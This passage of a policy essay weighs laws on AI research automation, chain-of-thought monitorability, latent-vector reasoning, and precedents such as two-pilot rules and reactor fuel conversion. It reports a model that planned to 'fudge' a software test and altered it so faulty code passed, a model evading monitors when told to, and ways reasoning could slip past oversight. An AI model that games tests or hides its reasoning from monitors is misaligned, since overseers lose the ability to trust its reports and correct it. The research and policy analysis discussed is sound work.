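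A law could base its levels of oversight on the AL0 to AL5 scale that Anthropic uses to rate its own research. A law that banned only AL5 (full automation) would have required no change at Anthropic, which reported no work at that level in August.

A stricter law might require a person to approve every change an agent makes to the code. If 30,000 agents each finished four changes a day and each change took 15 minutes to review, the company would need 3,750 full-time reviewers. It would have to run far fewer agents, or its reviewers would start clicking "approve" without reading the changes.

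A third possibility is to require approval from senior researchers only before an agent starts a large training run or an experiment above a set number of chips. These decisions are few enough for the researchers to consider properly, and the runs and experiments are hard to hide because they use so much computing. But the researchers would be judging plans that AI had written and relying on results that AI had summarised. To keep their judgement independent, the law might also have to require people to rerun some of the experiments themselves.

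Two other bills would also create a new Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A licence required only at release would not cover a model that a company kept for its own researchers, who could use it to build a successor. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three. The version introduced in July would have required companies to report risks from internal use, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, and permanently barred states from making their own rules. It would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The revised version,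 like the other two bills, lets states pass stricter rules.

### Critics on both sides

Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", as Common Dreams reported. The example of the six models supports him if progress is as fast as in the example and the agency never extends the wait. If each model improved the pace only slightly, a 90-day wait would hold back little progress, and there would be little acceleration to prevent.

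Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, oppose judging models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. A ban on automated AI research would remove the need to judge each model, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much help from AI counts as automation.

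Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, mostly agreed with the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. In October the company had circulated a draft bill. The bill would have let the government block a model only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Commerce Department would also have had to ask a federal judge to block the model. A waiting period applies before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, so it is hard to reconcile with such a law.

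Other critics worry that regulators would abuse their powers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His worry has some precedent, since the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its terms. But the Commerce Department answers to a president who has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", so in the near term it seems more likely to leave its powers unused than to abuse them.

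Le Pogam also thinks that regulating the leading laboratories would let them write the rules and keep others out. This is a fair objection to compulsory audits and embedded evaluators, which cost a small company a larger part of its budget. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period, because a wait that applied only to models that advance the frontier would delay the leader but not a company catching up.

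### Rivals and the calendar

The leading company has little reason to wait alone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial", because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety rules let the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law that binds every American company at once would solve this problem as a penalty does in the two-firm table.

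The rule would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. In the example, the 90-day wait uses up just over six months by Model 6, which is the whole lead at the low end of his range. This assumes that Chinese companies progress as fast as an American company with no wait, which is generous to them. Amodei wants Congress to tighten chip export controls at the same time so that they cannot progress that fast.

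President Trump could also veto a federal law. Wiblin thinks supporters would struggle to override the veto unless they weakened the law so much that it achieved little. He expects that full automation of AI research could become possible in 2027, but most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin 18 months after it passed.

California could move sooner through an urgency measure or a special session. A law passed there in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect the day the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of both houses. Bills in a special session need only a simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ends. Only the governor can call a special session, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Becerra has praised the plan's safety standards, independent checks, incident reports and shutdown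 power, but did not mention the cap on AI research.

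## Keeping AI reasoning readable by agreement or rule

Companies that let agents do research, and regulators who allow it, still need a way to check the agents' work. For the surname fault, the fixed chain of prompts gives the programmer a list of suspect files to check. An agent trained end to end keeps no such list, and the closest thing is its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This might include a line such as "the apostrophe ends the database command early". A person can read this text, or another AI system can scan it for signs of trouble.

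OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict things of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. A law that preserved monitorability would not turn agents into tools, because an agent could still work overnight without approval, provided that someone could find out afterwards why it acted as it did.

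### Why models reason in words

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which does calculations on the output of the layer below. At the top, the model converts the result into a token, which is a word or part of a word, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, the model can do 100 steps in a row before it has to write a token. A problem that needs 5,000 steps in a row therefore takes at least 50 tokens, and those tokens have to carry the intermediate results.

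Developers did not choose this arrangement for safety. OpenAI explains that training rewards the final answer, so it favours whatever reasoning helps the model get there and doesn't penalise what the model writes along the way. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes the result to luck and lists ways to lose it by accident, such as including the reasoning in the material that training grades.

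Chains of thought have already exposed misbehaviour. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, 2025) describes a model that wrote that it intended to "fudge" a software test, then altered the test so that faulty code would pass. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the July attack on Hugging Face if it had been running.

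### Reasoning in vectors

Inside the model, each token is a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits of information, and a vector can hold far more, so writing a token discards most of what the model has just worked out. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips the writing and feeds the vector from the top layer straight back in at the bottom. According to *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), training replaces the written steps with vectors a few at a time, until the model writes only its answer.

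Hao and colleagues found that a single vector could represent several possible next steps, so the language model could explore them together instead of choosing one. Their method, Coconut, beat written reasoning on some logic problems that need a lot of search, with a better balance of accuracy and computation. In the simplified model, 50 such vectors would represent all 5,000 steps without any readable text.

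This evidence came from small models, and much of the research still uses them. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used models with up to about four billion parameters, roughly 1/250 as many as the trillion-parameter model that Surge AI's researchers trained as an agent.

A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. If the 100-layer model ran a block of 40 layers five times, it could do 260 steps between tokens, and the problem that needed 50 written tokens would need only 20. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. He adds that hiding part of the reasoning makes it harder for a competitor to train a cheaper model on it, which gives developers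 a second commercial reason to hide it.

### The monitorability tax

Even without a new design, a developer can choose how much of a model's reasoning to put into words. A larger model does more computing for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. In a 2025 study, OpenAI trained models whose initial training compute spanned a hundredfold range, then gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding. It found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length could match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model also used more computing power in total, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax.

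OpenAI's post gives the trade-off in a chart, so the figures below are invented.

| | Larger model, short reasoning | Smaller model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing units per token | 10 | 4 |
| Tokens of reasoning | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Total computing units | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| Tokens per second | 50 | 100 |
| Waiting time | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |

If both models solve the same share of problems, the tax is 12,000 units, or 60 per cent. An answer that cost 20 cents to produce would cost 32 cents, and the monitor would have four times as much text to read. The developer could instead use the 32,000 units to run the larger model, which could then write 3,200 tokens and would probably solve slightly more problems. The tax can therefore also be measured as a small loss of ability for the same number of units. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison but acknowledged that it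 could matter. It also trained each model only once and tested them on subjects close to their training, so the size of the tax in ordinary office work is uncertain.

A 60 per cent rise in computing cost is a small burden compared with a rule that makes an agent wait until morning for approval. Giving up looped transformers could cost much more. If a looped model needs half the computing power, a developer that keeps the ordinary design pays twice as much as its rival for the same work. If the saving is 90 per cent, it pays ten times as much. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much looping saves in a commercial model.

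Some ways of improving monitorability would cost companies less. OpenAI found that monitoring improved when the monitor asked a model follow-up questions about an answer, such as whether it had used a hint, and read the reasoning behind the replies. A company would pay for this only in cases that looked suspicious. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in three test models that they had deliberately made hard to monitor. If such training works on the largest models, the tax could fall to the cost of the extra training.

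### Promises and one release

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) was written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. It is unusual for so many competitors to sign one paper, but its recommendation is mild. Developers should "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that a move to designs that reason in vectors was probably the most worrying threat.

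In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, proposed norms for keeping AI reasoning readable. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) asks developers to publish monitorability tests, to avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", and to prefer designs that need written reasoning until researchers can understand reasoning in vectors equally well. The last two norms apply only "all else equal", and other considerations may override them, according to the brief. It gives the example of refusing a change that would make a model slightly more capable and its reasoning much less legible. It does not cover a change that halves the cost of running the model, which a competitor would be tempted to make.

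Seven months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described preserving monitorability as "a core goal" of its research. OpenAI called the decrease "substantial" in the accompanying system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra could also do many more tasks without written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI said that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall. It also began monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it called significant computing cost.

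The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used looped layers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry", Kahn reports. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. One of them, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had signed the 2025 paper (Constantin 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Daniel Kokotajlo, another signatory, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

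Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He and his colleagues published evidence for this in November, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that were better at predicting text before any further training, and models with certain design changes, could do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what its reasoning contained. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In a December 2025 study, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but had warned that larger runs might.

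Other developers report similar trouble. Google DeepMind said that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging compared to past models", although the reasoning remained legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, according to Davies and Bearman. No company in this group has promised to withhold a model whose reasoning falls below a stated level of readability. OpenAI was honest in reporting the decline, but it released Astra the same day, so the norm did little to restrain the company.

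### Disclosure, agreement and law

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, treat readable reasoning as a coordination problem like that of the two firms selling coding assistants. They consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, and argue that the choice depends on how large the monitorability tax turns out to be. They define the tax more broadly than OpenAI does, comparing the developer's overall cost with the benefit to society.

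Davies and Bearman start with disclosure. They considered 21 possible measures and ask developers to report five for each model:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and check the relevant details of the model's design;
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4;
- whether the reasoning reflects what the model actually did, for example whether it mentions a planted hint that changed the answer;
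- what share of harmful behaviour the monitor misses;
- how much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

Their audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found full disclosure only of the last measure. All three had partly reported the other four, but they defined and tested them so differently that outsiders cannot easily compare the results.

Disclosure doesn't change any payoff in the two-firm table, so it helps only because firms compete year after year. A firm can keep the more expensive design for as long as its rival does, and disclosure lets it see when the rival has stopped. Davies and Bearman hope that bad publicity will add to the pressure, but concede that Astra's release suggests reputation may not be enough. If the saving is large, the firms would need a contract with penalties, and antitrust authorities might object to competitors agreeing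 not to use a cheaper technology.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that companies report on their designs about every six months, with outside verification. Redwood is a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as products, because it costs a company less to abandon a design before it has built a business on it. Redwood's preferred measure is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can read. In a simplified example, an ordinary model has a depth of 100, a looped model has 260, and a Coconut model that feeds its vector back 50 times has 5,000.

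Lawmakers could do more than require reporting. According to Davies and Bearman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind suggest possible regulation to preserve transparent designs, and would make developers show that any departure from written reasoning does not make AI harder to monitor. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it. A licensing law that required a safety case might already have this effect, since OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its own safety case. Liability law could help too. Investigators partly reconstructed the Hugging Face attack by reading the agents' reasoning, so a legislature could require a developer that chose a design leaving no such record to prove its innocence.

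### A rule on the design or a rule on the score

A regulator could limit opaque serial depth, or it could require that a monitor catch a given share of misbehaviour in a test.

A limit on depth is easier to enforce because a model's design doesn't change from one test to the next, and the engineers who build and run the model know it. Redwood thinks verifiers might not even need to see the design, because interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year running its models and a looped design would halve the bill. Breaking the rule would save $1.5 billion, so with an even chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion to deter it. The regulator would have to estimate the saving to set such a large fine, so an order to withdraw the model would be simpler.

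But depth is an imperfect proxy for how well a model can be monitored. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied an experimental Google DeepMind model that does a larger share of its computing in vectors than an ordinary language model. They found it about as monitorable as Gemma 4, an ordinary model from the same company. A strict limit on depth might forbid a design like this for little benefit. The limit would also miss the causes of decline that OpenAI identified in training, and Redwood warns that agents could exchange information in vectors with only a small increase in depth. Like a compute cap, a depth limit would need regular revision.

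A minimum score targets the property people care about and leaves developers free to reach it however they can, but compliance is hard to measure. Suppose the law requires a monitor to catch 90 per cent of a model's misbehaviour, and an inspector plants 100 cases to test this. A model whose misbehaviour is really caught 87 per cent of the time would pass by luck more than one time in five. If the developer could submit five slightly different versions, one would probably pass. Planting 1,000 cases would reduce the chance of a lucky pass to below 1 per cent, but someone would have to write that many realistic cases and keep them secret.

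The score also depends on the monitor. OpenAI found that larger monitors and monitors that reasoned for longer generally did better, so a developer could pass with a strong monitor and then save money by running a weaker one on its customers' work. Davies and Bearman want companies to disclose any important difference between the two. They don't prescribe a particular test, partly because developers would train for it, but a law with penalties has to name one. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offer a candidate that is inexpensive to run. Another AI model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. They present it as a complement to tests of models that are trying to deceive, so a legislature that adopted it alone would be using it in a way they did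 not intend.

Shah and Dragan's suggestion combines the two kinds of rule. Designs within the depth limit would need no special approval, while a developer that exceeded the limit would have to pass the monitoring test. Inspectors could then spend their time on a few unusual models, and a company with a design like DiffusionGemma's could still sell it. However, ordinary models would not be tested, and they may also lose monitorability as they grow.

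Either rule requires giving outsiders access to the AI's reasoning. Companies resist publishing raw reasoning because rivals could train on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. The Frontier Model Forum adds that publication would tempt developers to tidy the reasoning up. The compromise is to give access to a few trusted evaluators. Companies have already shown METR raw chains of thought from internal models under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators similar access. Anthropic would "generally seek" to share details of a design when they are highly relevant to a risk, but worries about leaks.

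A rule in one country would impose the tax on its own developers while foreign rivals avoided it, so if the tax is large, a treaty would be needed. Interviews with employees would be weak evidence of compliance if a government could coach them. Testing is also hard, because a country could submit a more readable model than the one it runs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements describes methods that could catch a substituted model, but warns that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-funded state. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that would put special verification hardware in data centres and run sensitive checks in a facility that both sides had inspected. Delaney and colleagues want governments to start building verification tools now, before anyone knows how large the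 tax will be.

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so researchers can calculate those models' opaque serial depth without an inspector. A treaty would have to concentrate on models that companies and governments keep private.

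## Older technologies where law kept a safer but costlier design

A mandate for readable or tool-like AI would make companies give up something that customers will pay for. Campaigners reply that societies have refused powerful and profitable technologies before, and the Future of Life Institute cites bans on human cloning and biological weapons as proof. Biological weapons are a weak example, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them and then ran a huge secret programme. Cloning is a better example, but two other cases are closer to a mandate for tool-like AI, because the law allows the activity and requires a safer, costlier way of doing it. American rules push research reactors to stop using fuel that a thief could make into a bomb, and require airliners to carry two pilots.

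### Research reactors and bomb-grade fuel

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and isotopes for medicine instead of electricity. Their fuel depends on uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Some use fuel enriched to as much as 93 per cent, enough for a nuclear explosive, and universities guard their reactors lightly compared with weapons plants, according to Physics Today. Low-enriched uranium, with less than 20 per cent uranium-235, is far less useful to a thief.

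It is also a worse fuel unless engineers redesign it. Fuel at just under 20 per cent needs nearly five times as much uranium as fuel at 93 per cent to fit the same amount of uranium-235 into the same space. The neutron output of research reactors rose almost a billionfold in the 20 years after 1942, and highly enriched fuel made much of that increase possible, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016).

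In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, restricted the use of highly enriched uranium in research reactors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations on the use of highly enriched uranium*, a new research reactor may use this fuel only if the applicant shows that the reactor has a "unique purpose". Once low-enriched fuel that the NRC accepts for an existing reactor is available, that reactor must replace its highly enriched fuel and may not acquire more, unless it has the same exemption.

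The operator also has to convert only if the federal government will fund the work. Without funding, the operator says so in writing and files again a year later. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Limitations on the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium*, from about 2014, estimates that this takes ten hours a year. At the NRC's hourly rate, the paperwork for keeping the highly enriched fuel cost $2,740 a year.

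Compliance is easy to check because every reactor operator needs a licence to hold the fuel and must obtain more as it burns up.

Conversion has gone well for ordinary reactors and poorly for the most demanding ones. In *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, the NNSA, the US Energy Department agency that runs the conversion programme, counts 104 reactors worldwide that have converted or shut down. The American Nuclear Society's *The ongoing effort to convert the world's research reactors* gives 71 conversions and 31 shutdowns. The National Academies found that very few reactors had shut down because of the campaign against bomb-grade fuel. Most closed because they were obsolete, had no current mission or cost too much. The NNSA also counted a reactor as converted as soon as operators had inserted one low-enriched fuel assembly. The University of Michigan's reactor met that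 definition in 1981, but its used bomb-grade fuel stayed on site until 1987.

Most of these reactors are abroad, where the NRC's rule does not apply. The United States persuaded other countries to convert, partly by offering to take back used fuel it had supplied. This approach worked less well where governments did not share the goal. By the end of 2014, Russia had converted one of its own research reactors under the programme, and cooperation was weakening.

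Six American reactors are still waiting for a new fuel, a dense alloy of uranium and molybdenum. In 2009 the Energy Department expected to have the fuel approved by 2011 and to finish the whole programme by 2018. By 2016 those dates had slipped to 2022 and 2035. Dix (2024) reported in *NRC Commission Meeting on the Research and Test Reactors Regulatory Program* that the fuel needed about four more years of tests. In June 2026, 40 years after the rule, officials met to discuss what the reactors at MIT, the University of Missouri and the National Institute of Standards and Technology still needed before they could convert, according to the NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026).

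A small number of research reactors use most of the highly enriched fuel, so the few that have not converted matter more than their number suggests. The programme aimed to replace the fuel without a significant loss of performance, so the reactors that converted gave up little, and those that would have lost a lot kept the dangerous fuel. The National Academies committee wanted wider discussion of the alternatives, including accepting lower performance and closing ageing reactors, neither of which the 1986 rule requires.

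### The second pilot

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Composition of flight crew* (2010) requires American airlines to have at least two pilots in every aircraft and bars one person from filling two required roles at once. A looser rule for smaller commercial operators requires a second pilot only in aircraft with ten or more passenger seats.

ATI's *The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019), from a British institute that funds aviation research, reports that cockpit crews of five were common 50 years earlier. The De Havilland Comet of 1952 had four, the Boeing 747-300 of 1983 had three, and the Airbus A350 of 2015 has two. Machines took over the work of the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer, but the law has stopped crews from shrinking below two.

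According to ATI, crews account for up to 13 per cent of an airline's operating costs, excluding fuel, and on an airliner with three cabin crew the pilots account for 67 per cent of that. Removing the second pilot would therefore save at most about 4.4 per cent. Airlines worldwide earned only $7.54 in profit per passenger in one year that ATI cites. If an airline spent $175 per passenger on everything except fuel, it would save up to $7.70 and could double its profit, until its rivals did the same and fares fell. Nusca (2017), in *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly In a Fully Automated*, reported an estimate by the bank UBS that airlines could save $35 billion a year, but only with no pilots at all.

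Airlines would find it almost impossible to break the two-pilot rule in secret, because cabin crew, airport staff and the missing pilot's union would notice. The ALPA union campaigns to keep two pilots on the flight deck at all times. Many passengers are also reluctant to give up pilots. According to Kottasová's *Pilot-Free Planes Could Save Airlines Billions*, only 17 per cent of travellers in the UBS survey would fly without one. They might accept one pilot more readily than none.

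Airlines and regulators have nevertheless pushed for smaller crews. More than 40 countries asked the United Nations' aviation body for help with the change, according to Whitley's (2022) *Airlines want you to get comfortable with flying without a co-pilot*. Airbus and Cathay Pacific planned to let one pilot fly the A350 at cruising altitude while the other rested, starting in 2025. Long flights could then carry two pilots instead of three or four, according to The Standard's *Cathay working with Airbus on single pilot system for long haul flights*.

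The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of that idea. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on simulator experiments, interviews and a large survey, and concluded that nobody can currently show it to be as safe as flying with two pilots. They identified several problems:

- In one simulation, a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague has become incapacitated. Existing sensors are slower and less accurate.
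- A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the same pilot may have only 15 seconds to put on an oxygen mask.
- Nobody checks the work of a pilot flying alone. In one experiment a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

The researchers also expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. Manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so better evidence could change the result. EASA now wants airlines to try new cockpit technology with both pilots present before it considers removing one.

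Private jets show what happens when waivers are easy to get. Starting in 1984, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let one pilot fly some Cessna business jets certified for two. It granted the first exemption to Cessna and later ones to training companies, which approved individual pilots but were not involved in their later flights. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports incomplete records, improper tests and falsified documents. Of 14 exemption holders in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended.

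The FAA also found that these jets had about twice the accident rate of similar models certified for one pilot, and it ended the exemptions in September 2026. It counted accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, so heavier use of the older jets could explain some of the difference. Industry groups have asked for the data, and the head of the FAA said in October that he was open to another way of allowing single-pilot flying again, according to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*.

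### Cloned and edited babies

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only lamb to survive from 277 reconstructed eggs. Many governments then banned reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made placing a cloned embryo in a woman punishable by up to ten years in prison, but scientists could still create cloned embryos for research under licence. The United States has no federal ban, although several states have their own. A non-binding United Nations declaration of 2005 called on countries to prohibit human cloning.

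No clinic has shown that it can produce a cloned baby, so nobody can say how much profit these laws prevented, but it was probably small. Infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and few people want a child who is a copy of someone else. The high failure rate would also have put mothers and babies at great risk. Cloning therefore had little or no competitive advantage over the lawful alternatives, and may even have been less competitive, so it is weak evidence that a ban can hold against strong commercial pressure.

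A related norm, against starting pregnancies with gene-edited human embryos, has been broken. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade such pregnancies, but no specific criminal law did. He had forged ethics approval, and a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. A third child with edited genes had been born before the verdict. China later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

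The authorities acted only after the gene-edited twins were born, so the rule did not prevent the harm. But gene editing had only a small advantage over the legal alternative here too, because doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation. Other clinics had little reason to copy He Jiankui, and his method needed patients, embryos and a laboratory each time.

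AI Impacts, a research group on AI's development, has looked for "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people held back from despite an incentive to pursue them. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by its researcher Katja Grace, lists human cloning and genetic engineering as examples. Grace argued that countries barely pursued these technologies even though they might have gained an advantage, and that they held back without much explicit coordination. Her list also includes cases where people gave up much more. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills around 500,000 people a year worldwide. This shows that societies sometimes hold back even from technologies they want.

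The list is weaker evidence about how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried and failed to restrain. Grace wondered whether countries had held back from some weapons because the weapons were not very useful. The strep A vaccine had no rich industry behind it, and no government feared that a rival would get it first.

### What helped these rules, and what AI lacks

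The two-pilot rule is the best precedent for a mandate, because airlines compete hard and would save real money by dropping a pilot. The rule also protects a careful airline from the pressure in the two-firm table, since its rivals have to pay for a second pilot too. However, an aircraft flies no faster with one pilot than with two, so dropping one would save an airline little more than wages and training. A software company that drops human review also avoids waiting for it, an advantage that grows without a natural limit as models get faster.

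Buyers also helped keep the safer designs in use. Passengers are aboard the aircraft, and parents want a healthy child, so both have reason to prefer the safer option. Reactor operators shared the goal less because physicists wanted the neutrons, and the government had to pay for conversion and develop the new fuel itself. A company that buys a coding agent may prefer the riskier one if strangers bear the harm.

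Regulators could also monitor these older technologies. The NRC oversees a small number of reactors that need fresh fuel, and a missing pilot is easy to notice. Cloning was harder to supervise, since thousands of fertility clinics could have tried it, but demand was low. An AI model is not used up by running it, and anyone can copy a published one. Chips are the nearest equivalent to reactor fuel, though they last for years. A single published model could be run as a million agents, far more than the three children born from He Jiankui's illegal embryo editing.

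Turning a tool into an agent is more like the Cessna case than the airline one. A pilot could fly the jet alone without rebuilding it, just by leaving the other seat empty. The FAA licensed training companies that never saw the flights, much as a regulator might approve a developer that never sees what customers build with its model. If the training companies had been responsible for each flight, as airlines are, they would have had more reason to check who was flying.

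The reactor rule could be a model for a mandate when the safer design is not ready. A legislature could require developers to use a readable or compositional design once a public body had certified one that performed about as well. Developers would then lose little by complying, and the legislature could fund the research in the meantime. But the NRC has accepted 40 years of delay at its hardest sites, and the reactors' needs changed slowly over that time. An AI design that took until 2028 to match today's best agents would have to compete with the agents of 2028. The mandate would therefore need to set a fixed level of performance that was good enough, even if unsafe designs had since surpassed it.

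A "unique purpose" exemption would also cause more trouble in AI than it did for reactors. Around 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had only two requests for the exemption, so it could study each reactor. In AI, thousands of companies could claim that their work needed an agent, and their claims would be strongest for the most capable systems.

Rules are also easier to apply before people rely on the technology they restrict. The NRC could refuse highly enriched fuel to new reactors as soon as its rule took effect, but removing it from existing ones took decades. Airlines that want smaller crews have to prove that the change is safe, because two pilots are already the norm. Lawmakers would have a similar advantage in restricting a kind of AI that nobody yet uses, such as a system that builds its successor with no human involvement. Many companies already use coding agents, so a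 law restricting them would take away something people rely on.

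## Safety agendas that expected safe designs to compete

Several research programmes on safer AI hoped to find a design good enough that developers would choose it without a legal requirement. Others accepted from the start that their design would be slower or weaker, and gave less explanation of why anyone would use it. A mandate changes the prospects of both, because a design then has to match the best system the law allows instead of the best agent anyone could build.

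### Keeping up with agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that anyone would need a general-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of advanced AI usually imagined a mind pursuing goals, while developers were producing systems that performed tasks. He proposed comprehensive AI services, a model in which many such systems together can do any work people want, including research on AI itself. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A superhuman translator would qualify, even if it needed to know a great deal about history and engineering.

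Drexler assumed that a general agent would offer nothing compelling that a collection of AI services lacked. Customers have disagreed, as Gwern predicted they would. The company that He and colleagues studied raised its spending on a coding agent twentyfold in nine months. An owner who wants more money can tell an agent to earn some, but with a collection of services, someone has to decide which one to use next.

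*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, accepts much of it but faults it for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many jobs. After reading the report, its author had expected companies to train a separate model from scratch for each task. A model that only translates is hard to turn into an agent, but a foundation model that translates can also write code and plan a project, so it may need only a loop to become one.

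Drexler's definition has held up better than his premise, partly because it is so broad. The reference entry counts even systems trained by reinforcement learning as services if they work in separate episodes. The agent that repaired the surname fault had one job and stopped when it was done, so it was also a service. A world of bounded services could therefore look much like Anthropic's internal platform, where 30,000 agents work and people see very little of what they do.

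Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, treated competitiveness as a requirement for safety methods. In essays from around 2017, he wanted the alignment tax to be small, meaning that an aligned system should perform about as well as the unaligned one its developer could have built with similar resources.

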